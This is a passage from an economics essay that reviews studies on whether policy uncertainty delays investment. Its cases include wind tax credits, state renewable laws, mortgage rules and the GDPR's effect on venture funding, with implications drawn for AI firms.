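A contract with one price if Congress renewed the tax credit and another if it didn't would break the deadlock. According to an investor quoted in Barradale's working paper, utilities avoided such contracts partly because they didn't want Congress to find out what they would pay without the credit. The deadlock also depends on utilities having enough bargaining power to capture the credit. They seem to have had that power. When one utility asked for bids with and without the credit in 2005, the two sets of bids differed by exactly the credit's value.

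This is some of the strongest evidence that uncertainty can do more harm than an unfavorable rule, at least for a while. In Barradale's example, a developer can still build after learning that the credit has gone, but not while unsure about it. The credit itself also mattered. In a 2006 survey of people who had attended wind-energy conferences, 91% of those who answered thought some projects would go ahead if the credit disappeared forever, but on average they expected only about a third as many. If they were right, losing the credit would have stopped about two-thirds of projects for good, while uncertainty might stop nearly all new contracts for a year, after which many would go ahead.

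Developers also rushed to build before the credit's expiry dates. They installed 13,128 megawatts of wind power in 2012, when the credit was due to expire at the end of the year. No other year had come close when DeSmog published *Uncertainty Over Tax Credits Causing Turmoil In Renewable Energy Sector* (2014). This fits Hassett and Metcalf's model, in which firms hurry to claim a credit that may disappear. A wind farm that began operating before the deadline kept the credit for ten years. The rules soon changed, and to meet the 2013 deadline a developer needed only to have made a small initial investment. Such a deadline encourages developers to start projects early but not necessarily to finish them.

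### Governments with a record of reversal

Investors may also distrust a policy because of what the same government did before. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, tested this on state laws that require a certain share of electricity to come from renewable sources. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to open their electricity industries to competition, and 8 later repealed them. Fabrizio used these repeals to measure distrust, because an investor might reasonably suspect that the same 8 states would also abandon their renewable targets.

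*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gives figures for 1990 to 2010. In states without a repeal, new renewable capacity rose from 28 megawatts a year before the renewable law to 204 afterwards, an increase of 176. In states with a repeal, it rose from 45 to 108, an increase of 63. With controls for electricity prices, demand and other differences, the renewable laws had no statistically significant effect in states with a repeal.

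A wind farm can sometimes sell to buyers in neighboring states, whose laws don't depend on the home state's legislature. Fabrizio found that a record of repeal weakened investors' response to demand created by the state's own renewable law, but not to demand from the surrounding region. This makes it less likely that the states with repeals were simply bad places to build. Still, eight states are a small group, and distrust has two effects, as the lawsuits did in Dorsey's study. An investor who thinks a helpful law may disappear expects less help on average and is less sure how much there will be.

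Ontario's experience was similar. In 2003 the Canadian province set a target of 2,700 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2010 and reached barely half. Texas, which had set a target of 5,880 megawatts by 2015, had far exceeded it by 2010. Holburn (2012) names greater regulatory risk in Ontario as one of several causes. Because Ontario and Texas also differ in many other ways, comparing them can't establish how much regulatory risk mattered.

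### Whether firms wait as long as they should

None of the studies so far shows whether these firms held back by a sensible amount. Oil drilling offers a way to check, because the price of options on oil rises when traders expect bigger swings in the oil price. Kellogg (2010), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, combined these expectations with detailed records of wells drilled in Texas. When expected volatility changed, companies adjusted their drilling by about the amount that is optimal under option theory. Kellogg also found that companies would have lost significant sums by ignoring the changes, and that traders' expectations explained drilling better than past volatility did.

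Kellogg's study concerns prices, not policy. Nobody sells options on the outcome of a court case about mercury, and a company may face only one such case. The result suggests that firms wait sensibly when they can measure the uncertainty they face. It doesn't show that they judge legal risks equally well, and they could wait too long or not long enough.

### Counting uncertain news

Studies of single rules can't show what policy uncertainty does to a whole economy. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (January 2026), Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues published an index of this uncertainty in the United States since 1985. They searched 7.87 million articles in four large newspapers and calculated the share each month that mentioned both climate policy and some form of the word "uncertain".

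The index alone can't separate uncertainty from stringency, because a proposal for a strict law produces both. So the researchers listed 146 events between 1985 and 2019, such as bills, court decisions and withdrawals from treaties. For each one, they measured how much newspaper coverage of climate policy jumped between the two days before the event and the two days starting with it. They then coded whether the event tightened policy, loosened it or did neither, removed the part of the jump that this direction explained, and used the rest as their measure of a change in uncertainty.

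The method works because climate policy can become less predictable whether it is getting stricter or looser. *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, gives two examples. Uncertainty rose in 2009, when Congress took up a bill to cap emissions, and in 2017, when the government announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement.

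A 50% rise in the index, roughly the increase over the 2016–2020 election cycle, reduced economic output by about 0.5% and private investment by nearly 2% after two years. Among 11,871 listed companies, average investment fell by 2% and spending on research and development by 1.6%. Firms whose exposure to climate change was unusually high at the time cut investment by a further 0.8%. The estimated effects on industrial production and unemployment were weaker when the measure also included the direction of policy. This suggests that studies that mix the stringency of policy with uncertainty about it can understate the damage from uncertainty as well as overstate it.

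The fall in research spending matters for AI because it suggests that uncertainty about policy discourages research, whereas uncertainty about whether a project will work can make a firm more willing to start it, as in Crouzet and Eberly's model. Wang, Wurgler and Zhang (2023), in *Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, found the same effect of policy uncertainty among Chinese firms that depended on environmental subsidies. Changes in the weather alter air pollution, and through it the allocation of subsidies, independently of what the firms do. Where the weather made subsidies less predictable, firms did less green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer researchers. In the US study, though, firms with high climate exposure were spending more on research three years later, perhaps to adapt.

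A sample of listed companies also leaves out start-ups. The nearest evidence on firms without much money comes from *Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023). Firms that struggled to raise finance were less likely to invest in reducing pollution, especially when environmental policy was uncertain, such as around a close election for state governor.

### Firms that invested anyway

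Gavriilidis and colleagues found that oil, gas, mining and utility companies invested more, at least in the short term, after climate policy became less certain, but cut research sharply. They suggest that these companies may have hurried to build fossil-fuel projects before stricter rules arrived, so uncertainty seems to have brought forward some of the investment that climate policy was supposed to prevent.

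Power companies may also invest when theory predicts they will wait. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that German power companies went ahead with investments while the rules of the EU's carbon-trading system were still unsettled. This is consistent with the theory if a company would lose enough by waiting, for example because old plants need replacing or a rival might take the best site. A forecast that unsettled rules will delay investment therefore has to start with what the firm would lose by waiting.

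Brooke Wang's findings are harder for option theory to explain. She found that US polluters adopted more technology to reduce emissions when climate policy uncertainty was high, the opposite of what Dorsey found. Wang also reports that polluting firms in these periods faced more EPA penalties and enforcement, higher compliance costs and larger withdrawals by institutional investors, so doing nothing had become more expensive. The lawsuits in Dorsey's study gave firms reason to expect a weaker rule, and they bought less equipment, while Wang's firms had reason to expect tougher treatment and bought more. In both cases, stringency could explain the direction of the change, with uncertainty affecting only its size or timing.

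### How far AI projects resemble power plants

Like power companies, AI developers face large sunk costs, since the money spent on a training run is as hard to recover as the cost of a scrubber. Both also have cheaper options that they can reverse. Coal plants burned cleaner coal while they waited, and an AI company can pay to use another developer's model instead of training its own.

The biggest difference is how long the assets last. The coal units Dorsey studied were on average 37 years old in 2004, and the wind farms Barradale studied typically sold their power under 20-year contracts. A leading AI model often has a better successor within a year or so. When a power company delays a plant by a year, it can usually run the plant a year longer. An AI developer can't, because rivals will make the model obsolete at about the same time whenever it comes out. A product that earns steadily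 for four years before becoming obsolete loses a quarter of its earnings if it launches a year late. For the start-up with the screening tool, a 24% loss was enough to make investing at once the better choice. With lifetimes this short, many AI firms should wait less than power companies.

A future rule can also do less harm to a short-lived asset. A power plant that opened in December 2026 would spend nearly all its life under rules that apply from December 2027, while an AI model released the same day might earn most of its money before then. A distant and uncertain rule should therefore deter the next model less than it would the next power plant.

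A data centre is much closer to a power plant than an AI model is, because its building and grid connection can last for decades, even though its chips don't. Founding a company is also a longer commitment than launching a model, since investors usually expect it to pay off through several generations of products. The energy studies are therefore a better guide to whether people build data centres or start companies than to whether an existing company releases its next model.

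AI firms also know less about the rules they are waiting for than owners facing the mercury rule did. Those owners knew what the rule required and when, and doubted only whether the government would enforce it, so they could buy the right equipment early. A developer whose duties depend on unfinished standards may not know what to buy, which makes waiting more attractive and may offset some of the effect of short lives.

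If AI firms respond as the coal plants did, many will switch to choices they can reverse. A start-up might rent a model for a few years instead of training one, and pay more for each customer it serves. Measured investment would fall, although the start-up would still be selling much the same product.

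## What unsettled policy did to investment and lending in finance

The energy studies mostly follow one rule or subsidy at a time. Finance researchers have more often asked whether companies in general invest less when government policy is hard to predict. To answer that, they need a monthly measure of how unpredictable policy is, which they usually derive from newspapers.

### Counting uncertain articles

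Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten large US newspapers from 1985 onwards. They counted articles that contained "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one of the policy terms "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House". They divided each paper's monthly count by the number of articles it published that month, rescaled the results so that all ten papers varied by the same amount, averaged across the papers, and set the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100.

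To choose the policy terms, they trained students to read 12,009 articles and judge whether each one really discussed uncertainty about economic policy. They then tried about 32,000 combinations of terms and kept the one that best matched the students' judgments. Adding "tax", for example, would have caught more relevant articles but also too many irrelevant ones, such as a market report that mentioned tax-exempt securities. The quarterly index built from the chosen terms has a correlation of 0.86 with one built from the students' readings. An index based on the five most Republican-leaning papers is nearly the same as one based on the five most Democratic-leaning papers.

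Dramatic political events don't always raise the index much. The US government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996 produced more than 8,000 articles but no large spike, because fewer than 2% of the articles mentioned uncertainty.

Like the climate policy index, though, it can't by itself separate uncertainty from stringency. Journalists also rarely report that uncertainty has fallen, which was the main subject of only 5% of the articles the students judged relevant. Doubt about a policy's economic effects came up in 47% of those articles, and such doubt can persist long after the government has settled the text.

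### Companies that cut investment

Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used an earlier version of the index that also included expiring tax provisions and disagreement among economic forecasters. The paper covered 10,278 US companies between 1987 and 2013, according to Szudejko's digest summary (2016). When the index doubled, companies' quarterly investment rates fell by an average of 8.7%. The index nearly tripled during the 2008 financial crisis, and Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) reports that uncertainty may explain almost a third of the 32% fall in investment at the time.

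The effect on investment grew for four or five quarters and lasted up to eight. Companies then invested more to catch up, as in Stokey's model, but the recovery took two to three years, longer than a leading AI model usually stays ahead.

If companies were holding back because waiting is valuable, those with the least recoverable investments should have cut the most. Gulen and Ion found that they did, and that companies dependent on government spending also cut more than others. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, an editorial in the journal that published the study, adds that the result held up when Gulen and Ion controlled for general economic uncertainty and doesn't depend on election years. In a related study of mergers, Ion and two colleagues found that, as option theory predicts, policy uncertainty discouraged deals more when they were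 hard to undo and less when competition made delay impossible.

Baker and colleagues compared companies by how much they sell to the federal government. Their index of policy uncertainty rose by 135% between 2006 and 2012. Their estimates imply that a rise of that size goes with a one-time fall of 0.68 percentage points in the quarterly investment rate of a company that makes a quarter of its sales to the government. The typical quarterly rate is 4.2%.

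They also built separate indexes for particular kinds of policy by counting only articles that contained additional terms related to that policy. When the index for financial regulation rose, the share prices of financial companies became more volatile. The government buys very little from these companies, so uncertainty about regulation is a more likely cause than uncertainty about government spending. Financial companies also invested less, but the estimated effect was only about a sixth as large as the effect of uncertainty about health care policy on health care companies.

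Gulen told Purdue that uncertainty about regulators' decisions "can be just as damaging as making the wrong decision". The study estimates the damage from uncertainty but not from a wrong decision, so it can't support that comparison.

### Whether the weak economy comes first

In a recession, governments consider new policies and journalists write about them. Companies also invest less because their customers buy less. The index would therefore rise as investment fell even if no company postponed a project because of policy.

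In *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, Akey, Julio and Liu (2023) tested how much the index itself reflects the state of the economy. The previous year's figures for wages, prices, employment, industrial production, consumer confidence and GDP explained 69.1% of its variation since 1985. They then split the index into the part that these figures predicted and the remainder, which still jumped at events such as the September 11 attacks and the 2011 dispute over the US debt ceiling. Investment fell when the predicted part rose, but the remainder had no reliable effect.

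The same test weakens the best evidence that companies wait. Akey and colleagues measured how reversible a company's investment is by how easily other industries could use its assets. Reversibility changed only the effect of the predicted part. Companies with specialised equipment may therefore have cut investment more because recessions hit them harder.

The figure of 69.1% probably overstates the problem. It comes from 72 predictors (six series with twelve monthly values each) and about 440 months of data, and even 72 series of random numbers would explain about a sixth of the variation. When Akey and colleagues condensed a wider set of economic data into three series, the share fell to 35.8%. The method may also remove some real effects of uncertainty. If unclear policy makes companies stop hiring in March and policy is still unclear in June, weak employment figures will "predict" the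 June index, and the test will attribute the fall in investment to the economy rather than to policy. Akey and colleagues accept that policy uncertainty may still matter, but they conclude that newspaper indexes can't show whether it does.

Baker and colleagues had similar doubts about their own estimates. A rise in the index like the one from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012 came before falls of about 6% in US investment and 1.1% in industrial production. When they controlled for a survey of consumer confidence, the effect on production shrank by a third to a half. They suggested that researchers look for changes in uncertainty that the economy doesn't cause, such as those from close elections.

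### Elections

Julio and Yook had already studied elections, in 48 countries. Countries vote in different years, so researchers can compare companies that face an election with companies elsewhere at the same moment. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012, companies invested 4.8% less in the year before a national election than in other years. They also increased their cash holdings by 5.4%. The investment cycle was stronger when the result was close and in politically sensitive industries, which makes it more likely that companies were reacting to politics. (Brandon Julio is also one of the critics of the newspaper indexes, so the objection to those indexes comes partly from a researcher who thinks political uncertainty does reduce investment.)

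Elections are an imperfect test, partly because governments in parliamentary systems can often choose the date, and the cycle was stronger in those countries. But prime ministers usually call early votes when the economy is strong, which would hide a fall in investment rather than create one. An election may also change how strict firms expect policy to be, for instance when a party that promises higher business taxes is catching up in the polls, and this is harder to rule out.

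Jens and Page (2024), in *Uncertainty, Precautionary Saving, and Investment*, found that companies begin to build up cash as early as a year before a scheduled election and cut investment several quarters later. They can prepare because they know the election date. Established companies may also respond first by saving when an AI rule has a published start date, and a researcher who looks only at investment would miss that response. A start-up living on its last funding round can't save in the same way.

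### An index of uncertainty about AI

The climate policy study described above answered the objection differently, by using only changes in uncertainty that coincided with dated events. Reyes (2026), in *Uncertainty*, applies that method to AI. Reyes collected more than 34,000 articles about AI from leading American, British and other European news outlets and measured how often they linked AI, the economy and uncertainty. The resulting index rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when the US president signed an executive order on AI that October, and when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025.

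News about AI often contains both optimism and doubt, so Reyes removed the part of the index that moved with general news about AI and the economy. He then kept the rest only for months with a recorded AI event. After an unexpected rise in AI uncertainty, US hourly earnings fell by about 0.1% and stayed lower, hours worked fell by nearly 0.2% for about ten months, and share prices fell by about 0.3%. Employment and industrial production hardly changed. The share price result depends on the method, because prices rose when Reyes did not separate doubt from good news.

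He argues that companies were mostly not postponing investment. In his explanation, workers who might be replaced lose bargaining power, and employers cut hours before they cut jobs. He also expects this uncertainty to last, because each advance in AI raises new questions, while doubt about a policy usually ends when the government decides.

The index tracks uncertainty about AI in general, not just about AI rules. New models, safety concerns and labour disputes can raise it, as can regulation. It is only weakly correlated with the policy index, and it rose sharply after late 2022 while the policy index stayed fairly quiet. It therefore can't show whether unsettled AI rules deter developers. A more useful index would also need a list of regulatory terms, like those Baker and colleagues used for health care and finance, and it would still be open to the objection about cause.

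### Banks waiting for the mortgage rule

Studying a single pending rule avoids part of that objection, because researchers can compare firms that face the same rule in the same economy. The closest example in finance is a US mortgage rule that followed the 2008 crisis. In 2010 Congress required lenders to make sure that borrowers could repay their mortgages. It offered lenders protection from lawsuits on loans that met the definition of a "qualified mortgage", but left regulators to write the definition.

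In May 2011 the Federal Reserve proposed two versions of a mortgage rule. One gave lenders that met stated conditions a safe harbour, a legal protection from penalties that would let them end unfounded lawsuits before trial. The other offered weaker protection that a lender might have to defend at trial. It also used the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments, without setting a maximum. Lenders guessed that the limit would fall between 36% and 43%, because other federal mortgage standards, one of them still a proposal, used those figures. In January 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a new agency that had taken over the rule, set the limit at 43% and included a safe harbour.

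For more than a year and a half, nobody knew whether a loan at a debt-to-income ratio of 40% would qualify, but a loan at 20% would pass any limit lenders expected. In the draft paper *Lending on hold*, Federal Reserve Board economists Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2015) examined 1.86 million mortgages from 2010 to 2014. The share of loans with ratios from 37% to 43% fell after the proposal, and the share with ratios below 21% rose. Both trends reversed once the final rule appeared.

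The researchers measured each bank's uncertainty using more than 2,500 letters, mostly from large banks, that lenders had sent to regulators about a proposed rule. They counted words from two existing lists, one of uncertain words and one of negative words, and divided the total by the length of the letter. They included negative words because lenders often repeated phrases from the proposal, which could distort a count of uncertain words alone. Banks that sent no letter scored zero.

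A bank whose score was one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average cut its loans in the doubtful range by 31% relative to its safest loans. Among banks that had sent letters, the cut was 20%. The more uncertain banks also made fewer loans in total, even though the market was recovering and lending was growing in most categories.

The effect on the number of loans is much less certain than the effect on the mix of loans. In the full sample, a one-standard-deviation rise in the score was associated with a fall of 1.57 standard deviations in the monthly number of loans in the doubtful range. Among banks that had sent letters, the fall was only 0.15, so most of the larger figure may reflect other differences between banks that wrote letters and banks that didn't. Loans with ratios below 21% also fell at these banks, by 0.19 standard deviations, although doubt about the limit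 gave banks no reason to avoid them.

A bank might also write a gloomy letter because its business was doing badly. Gissler and colleagues therefore used lawsuits under an older lending law, all of which had ended by 2004, before the housing boom. A bank that borrowers had often sued should care more about legal protection, and lawsuits that old can't be a result of the bank's troubles in 2011. Banks with more old lawsuits did write more uncertain letters and cut lending more. But these banks also stood to lose more under the weaker version of the rule. Counting negative words has the same drawback, because a bank that fully understands a proposal and hates it will use many of them. Both measures therefore reflect how strict banks expected the rule to be, as well as how uncertain they were about it.

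The draft's estimates for whole counties are harder to believe. A county with 1% more old lawsuits per person had almost 3% less lending per month while the rule was pending, so a county with 10% more would have had about a quarter less. In the version published in 2016, Gissler and colleagues are more cautious, describing the link between the rule-making and lending as a correlation and their evidence as "suggestive". They also consider other reasons for the cuts, such as demands from government-sponsored mortgage companies that banks take back bad loans.

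The timing doesn't fit the simple theory of waiting either. The rule applied only to new mortgages from January 2014, so a bank could have made any number of doubtful loans in 2012 without breaking it. The theory of grandfathering would predict a rush, and the draft mentions that banks might have wanted a last round of easy profits. It also suggests why they might have held back instead. Banks may have feared that they couldn't sell risky loans later, and changing their lending criteria and computer systems was expensive enough that they started early. In that case, they were partly adapting to the rule in advance instead of waiting for it.

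The recovery after January 2013 also does not prove that uncertainty had been the problem. American Banker's *CFPB mortgage rule is less restrictive than what was feared* reported that the final rule was much less onerous than many lenders had expected. Banks learned on the same day what the rule was and that it was milder than they had feared, and either could have made them lend more. After the settled rule took effect, however, a Federal Reserve survey of banks suggested that it had led them to make fewer loans, according to LexBlog.

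### Firms that entered because the rules were unclear

Unclear rules can also attract new firms. US law requires a company to register securities, such as shares, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public, unless an exemption applies. Registration is slow and expensive. In 2017 start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling digital tokens online, mostly without registering, while it was unclear which tokens counted as securities. That July the SEC announced that the tokens of one project, The DAO, were securities, but that the status of others would depend on their circumstances. Token sales continued to grow into 2018.

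Online lending had followed a similar path. Prosper opened in the United States in 2006 and LendingClub in 2007, and both let individuals fund other people's loans. In 2008, when both already had customers and a working business, the SEC treated these investments as securities, and each company stopped accepting new money from lenders for months while it registered.

These firms had good reason not to wait. A start-up that sells tokens collects the money immediately, so a strict rule two years later takes much less from it than from the maker of the screening tool, which earns its money slowly. A settled rule would not necessarily have helped token sellers either, because it would probably have required them to register, while an open question left some chance that they would not have to. New York settled the question for virtual-currency businesses in 2015 by introducing a licence, and several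 exchanges stopped serving customers in the state instead of applying.

Such cases can't show how many other founders stayed away, and soaring cryptocurrency prices would have attracted start-ups in 2017 under almost any rules. But they do show that uncertainty doesn't always favour incumbents. Large banks had licences and reputations to lose, so they mostly kept out of token sales and left the market to firms without either.

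## Was it the uncertainty or the rule? The case of European privacy law

The stages of the GDPR, the EU privacy law behind Meta's decision in 2024, are easier to tell apart than those of the US mortgage rule. The European Commission proposed the law in 2012, the EU adopted the final text on 14 April 2016, and the duties applied from 25 May 2018. Companies must protect personal data, have a legal ground for using it, and let people see, correct and erase the data held about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

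Regulators and courts took years to explain what the text meant. For example, a company may sometimes use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", but in 2018 start-ups could not be sure when that would be enough. Some of the explanations were also unwelcome. In the Schrems II ruling of 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, because it judged that American law protected the data too weakly. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), this complicated any online tracking that relies on American servers. Meta's complaint about slow regulators came eight years after the text became final.

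### What each explanation predicts

If uncertainty deters investors, investment should fall while the law is under negotiation, before April 2016, and recover as its meaning becomes clear. If the rule itself deters them, investment should fall when the duties start to cost money, in May 2018, and stay down.

A third possibility is that both the rule and uncertainty reduced investment, because doubt about enforcement can outlast the final text. Investment might then fall in May 2018, when fines become possible, and recover slowly as regulators and courts decide cases. The timing of the fall would suggest that the rule caused it, and only the recovery would show that uncertainty had contributed.

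Venture capital is a good place to test these predictions. Venture investors buy shares in young companies over a series of funding rounds, and commercial databases record the date of each round, the investors and usually the amount.

### Fewer deals from May 2018

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared start-ups in 24 EU countries with American ones between July 2017 and September 2018. Once the GDPR applied, the weekly number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American deals, and the average deal raised 39.6% less. Another common estimation method put the fall in the number of deals at 9%, and the data covered only four months under the new law.

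The published version of the study covers January 2014 to April 2019. It found that monthly deals fell 26.1% relative to the United States, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021). The fall was about 31% for start-ups that relied heavily on data and 30% for companies less than three years old.

A comparison with the United States could exaggerate the damage. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses one deal, but the gap with the United States widens by two. A boom in American start-ups would also make Europe look worse. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) therefore also compares Europe with countries such as Canada, Israel, India and Japan, and finds a similarly large fall, with the number of first funding rounds down 17.8%.

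The most recent work, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), focuses on American investment. It uses deals from 2014 to 2019 and a method called triple difference, which here compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. Comparing industries within Europe removes anything that affected all European start-ups, such as Brexit. Subtracting the same comparison for the United States removes anything that affected data-heavy industries everywhere. After the GDPR applied, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the others. This probably understates the total effect, because the less exposed industries have to obey the GDPR too.

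An April 2025 draft with the same title, by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), uses a simpler comparison of 97,717 deals in the two regions. It also finds a fall of about 19% for rounds with only American investors, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the method. Rounds in Europe led by Americans fell by 20.6%, compared with rounds in the United States led by Europeans. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the draft, puts the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year, but the underlying estimate is only weakly significant. Investors based in Europe also cut back, both at home and in the United States, so the GDPR can't have been the only thing affecting them.

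### The two years before the duties applied

These results show a clear fall in investment in May 2018, when the rule's duties began. Testing whether uncertainty did damage earlier would require investment data from before the rule was proposed in 2012. The data here start in 2014, in the middle of the negotiations, and the baseline is January 2014 to April 2016. If uncertainty had already reduced investment by then, the baseline is too low.

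There are still two ways to look for such an effect. If doubt had been growing during the negotiations, European deals should have fallen behind American ones between 2014 and 2016, but they didn't. If the final text had relieved investors, deals should have risen after April 2016. In the April 2025 draft, American-led deals in Europe rose by about 9% relative to the comparison group, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 28%, so the data are too noisy to tell whether investors were relieved.

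The lack of a fall in 2016 also counts against the view that the rule itself deterred investors. Venture investors buy stakes to sell them years later. Anyone who backed a European start-up in the summer of 2016 already knew the rule's final text, start date and maximum fine, and the start-up would make most of its money after the rule took effect in May 2018. If the known cost of the rule had been the problem, far-sighted investors would have reacted in 2016.

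In the published study by Jia, Jin and Wagman, deals for start-ups that sell to consumers fell significantly between the adoption of the text and May 2018, while deals for start-ups that sell to businesses fell only after May 2018. Consumer companies are more obviously exposed to a privacy law, so their investors could more easily foresee its effects. There is a similar hint in the April 2025 draft, where American investors who specialised in data-related companies led about 9% fewer European deals after the adoption, although this is one significant result among many comparisons. Both findings look like anticipation of a settled text, not a response to the uncertainty before it.

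For most other investors, something new must have happened in 2018, and Jia, Jin and Wagman point to the large technology platforms. Start-ups depend on these companies for advertising, app stores and payments. Apple, Google, Facebook and Shopify revealed how they would apply the GDPR only in the weeks before it took effect. Facebook told businesses that they were responsible for their own compliance. Google classified itself in a way that gave it more access to data and left publishers responsible for obtaining their users' consent. Investment started to fall in early May, a few weeks before the legal deadline and around the time of these announcements.

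Share prices fit this account. Motoki and Pinto (2025), in *Regulating data*, found that American companies exposed to the GDPR lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their market value, relative to other companies, in the week the regulation became enforceable. Its text and start date had been public for two years, so share prices should already have reflected it. The fall probably means that investors learned something new that week or had not been paying attention before.

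If investors learned something when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it was mostly bad news. Investment would then have fallen even as some of the uncertainty was disappearing, because the answers made data-based businesses look more expensive or riskier than investors had assumed. That would be a problem for the claim that settling a rule brings investment back. A start-up whose investors are hoping for a mild interpretation has a better chance of raising its next round while the question stays open.

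### Why Americans pulled back more

The best evidence that uncertainty mattered comes from which investors cut back most. Jia, Jin and Wagman's 2021 article groups investors by their distance from the start-up. After the GDPR began to apply, deals fell relative to the United States by 22.2% for investors from outside the EU, 15.8% for investors from another EU country and 12.1% for investors from the start-up's own country.

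All these start-ups had the same duties under the GDPR. A known compliance cost makes a company worth less to any owner, so it gives American investors no more reason to leave than German ones. But American investors find it harder to judge what the rule will mean in practice. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and some are stricter than others. The authority in charge is usually the one in the country where the company has its main base, and a local investor is more likely to know how that authority behaves.

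Americans also changed their role in the deals they did make. Most rounds have several investors, and one of them, the lead, usually examines the company, negotiates the terms and advises it afterwards. Jin and colleagues found that established American investors became less likely to lead European rounds or to invest alone, even after allowing for how active they were that quarter. In the April draft, American investors joined about 10% more rounds led by Europeans, which let them rely on a partner who understood the rules. (The draft also reports a 37-point rise in the probability that a European deal had investors from both sides of the Atlantic, but the coefficient it gives allows a rise of at most about 8 points.)

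American-led deals fell by about 23% for European start-ups that had never raised money before, and by about 16% when an earlier lead investor was investing again. An investor who already knows a company has less to find out about how it handles data, so the difference also suggests that the difficulty of judging compliance contributed to the fall.

The gap between Americans and Europeans could also come from their other options. American investors can easily find other companies to back at home, while European investors may have fewer alternatives, as Jia, Jin and Wagman acknowledge. If the GDPR made every European start-up slightly less attractive by a known amount, the investors with the best alternatives would still leave first. That would explain the order in which investors left even if there were no uncertainty, though it doesn't explain so well why Americans who stayed handed the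 lead to Europeans.

Uncertainty also has a different effect in these studies than in the theory of waiting. An investor who brings in a local partner relies on that partner's judgment instead of waiting for the rule to become clear, and often gives up influence over the company in exchange. The start-up still gets its money but may lose an experienced American adviser.

### How much investment came back

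In the April draft, the fall in deals involving American investors was largest in the first ten months, at about 26%. By the end of 2019 it had shrunk to about 15%. One would expect this partial recovery if uncertainty had caused some of the fall and investors were gradually learning how the law worked.

A recovery can also come from falling costs. Companies do much of the compliance work only once, such as mapping where they store personal data and writing the software that deletes it on request. As lawyers and software suppliers gain experience, later start-ups can comply more cheaply. The rule could therefore have cost new companies less in 2019 than in 2018, even if its meaning had been clear from the beginning.

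The missing 15% is just as hard to interpret. It could be the lasting effect of a strict rule, or the effect of questions that were still open at the end of 2019, when regulators had decided few large cases and the Schrems II ruling was still to come. The pandemic then disrupted venture investment everywhere, and the analysis stopped there. A sharper test would compare EU countries whose regulators gave clear guidance early with countries whose regulators didn't. If uncertainty was the main cause, investment should have recovered sooner where the guidance was better.

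European deals remained below their usual level, with no catch-up boom like the one in Stokey's model. But venture capital may be a poor place to look for such a boom, because a start-up that can't raise money often closes and abandons its project instead of postponing it.

The response was harsher among mobile apps. According to Silicon Continent, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. An app that earns very little isn't worth keeping if it brings even a small compliance cost or a small risk of a large fine. The exits are therefore consistent with either the rule or uncertainty about it as the cause, but they show that the response went beyond delay.

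### What patents show

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion about EU rules in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a July discussion paper from the London School of Economics. They studied the GDPR, the European Green Deal on climate and the AI Act, using 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and data on research spending. They consider the GDPR the cleanest test of regulation alone, because the EU had no matching subsidy programme for privacy technology.

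Their main finding is that European innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three. Between 2015–17 and 2019–22, patent applications in computer security and cryptography, their measure of privacy technology, grew by 22.6% in the EU and 47.4% in the United States, so Europe fell behind. But among patents with applicants from more than one country, or inventors from at least three, European applications grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%. Tomić and Dragičević treat these international patents as the better ones and conclude that the GDPR may have discouraged weak applications without harming serious research.

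The measure is questionable because it counts inventors in Lyon, Turin and Munich as an international team but not inventors in Boston, Austin and Seattle, so more cooperation within Europe would look like better quality. Tomić and Dragičević also built a comparison from American and Japanese data that had matched Europe's record before 2018. Europe's share in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower than this comparison afterwards, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. One of their checks also raised doubts about whether European and American privacy patents had followed similar trends before the GDPR.

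These findings are compatible with the venture studies because the two measure different things. The GDPR obliges companies to protect data, so it creates demand for security technology. A start-up that never found an investor for a shopping app built on personal data would probably not have applied for a cryptography patent. The venture studies also measure only a slowdown relative to the United States, which can happen without an absolute fall.

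The paper estimates that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending as a share of the economy. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research funding explain far more. But the estimate measures strictness with the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers things such as barriers to competition, not privacy law, so it can't show what the GDPR did. Digital research spending is more relevant. European companies spent between 15% and 18% as much on it as American ones throughout 2010–2022, with no visible change in 2018. Most of that spending comes from established companies, though, not from start-ups looking for their first investor.

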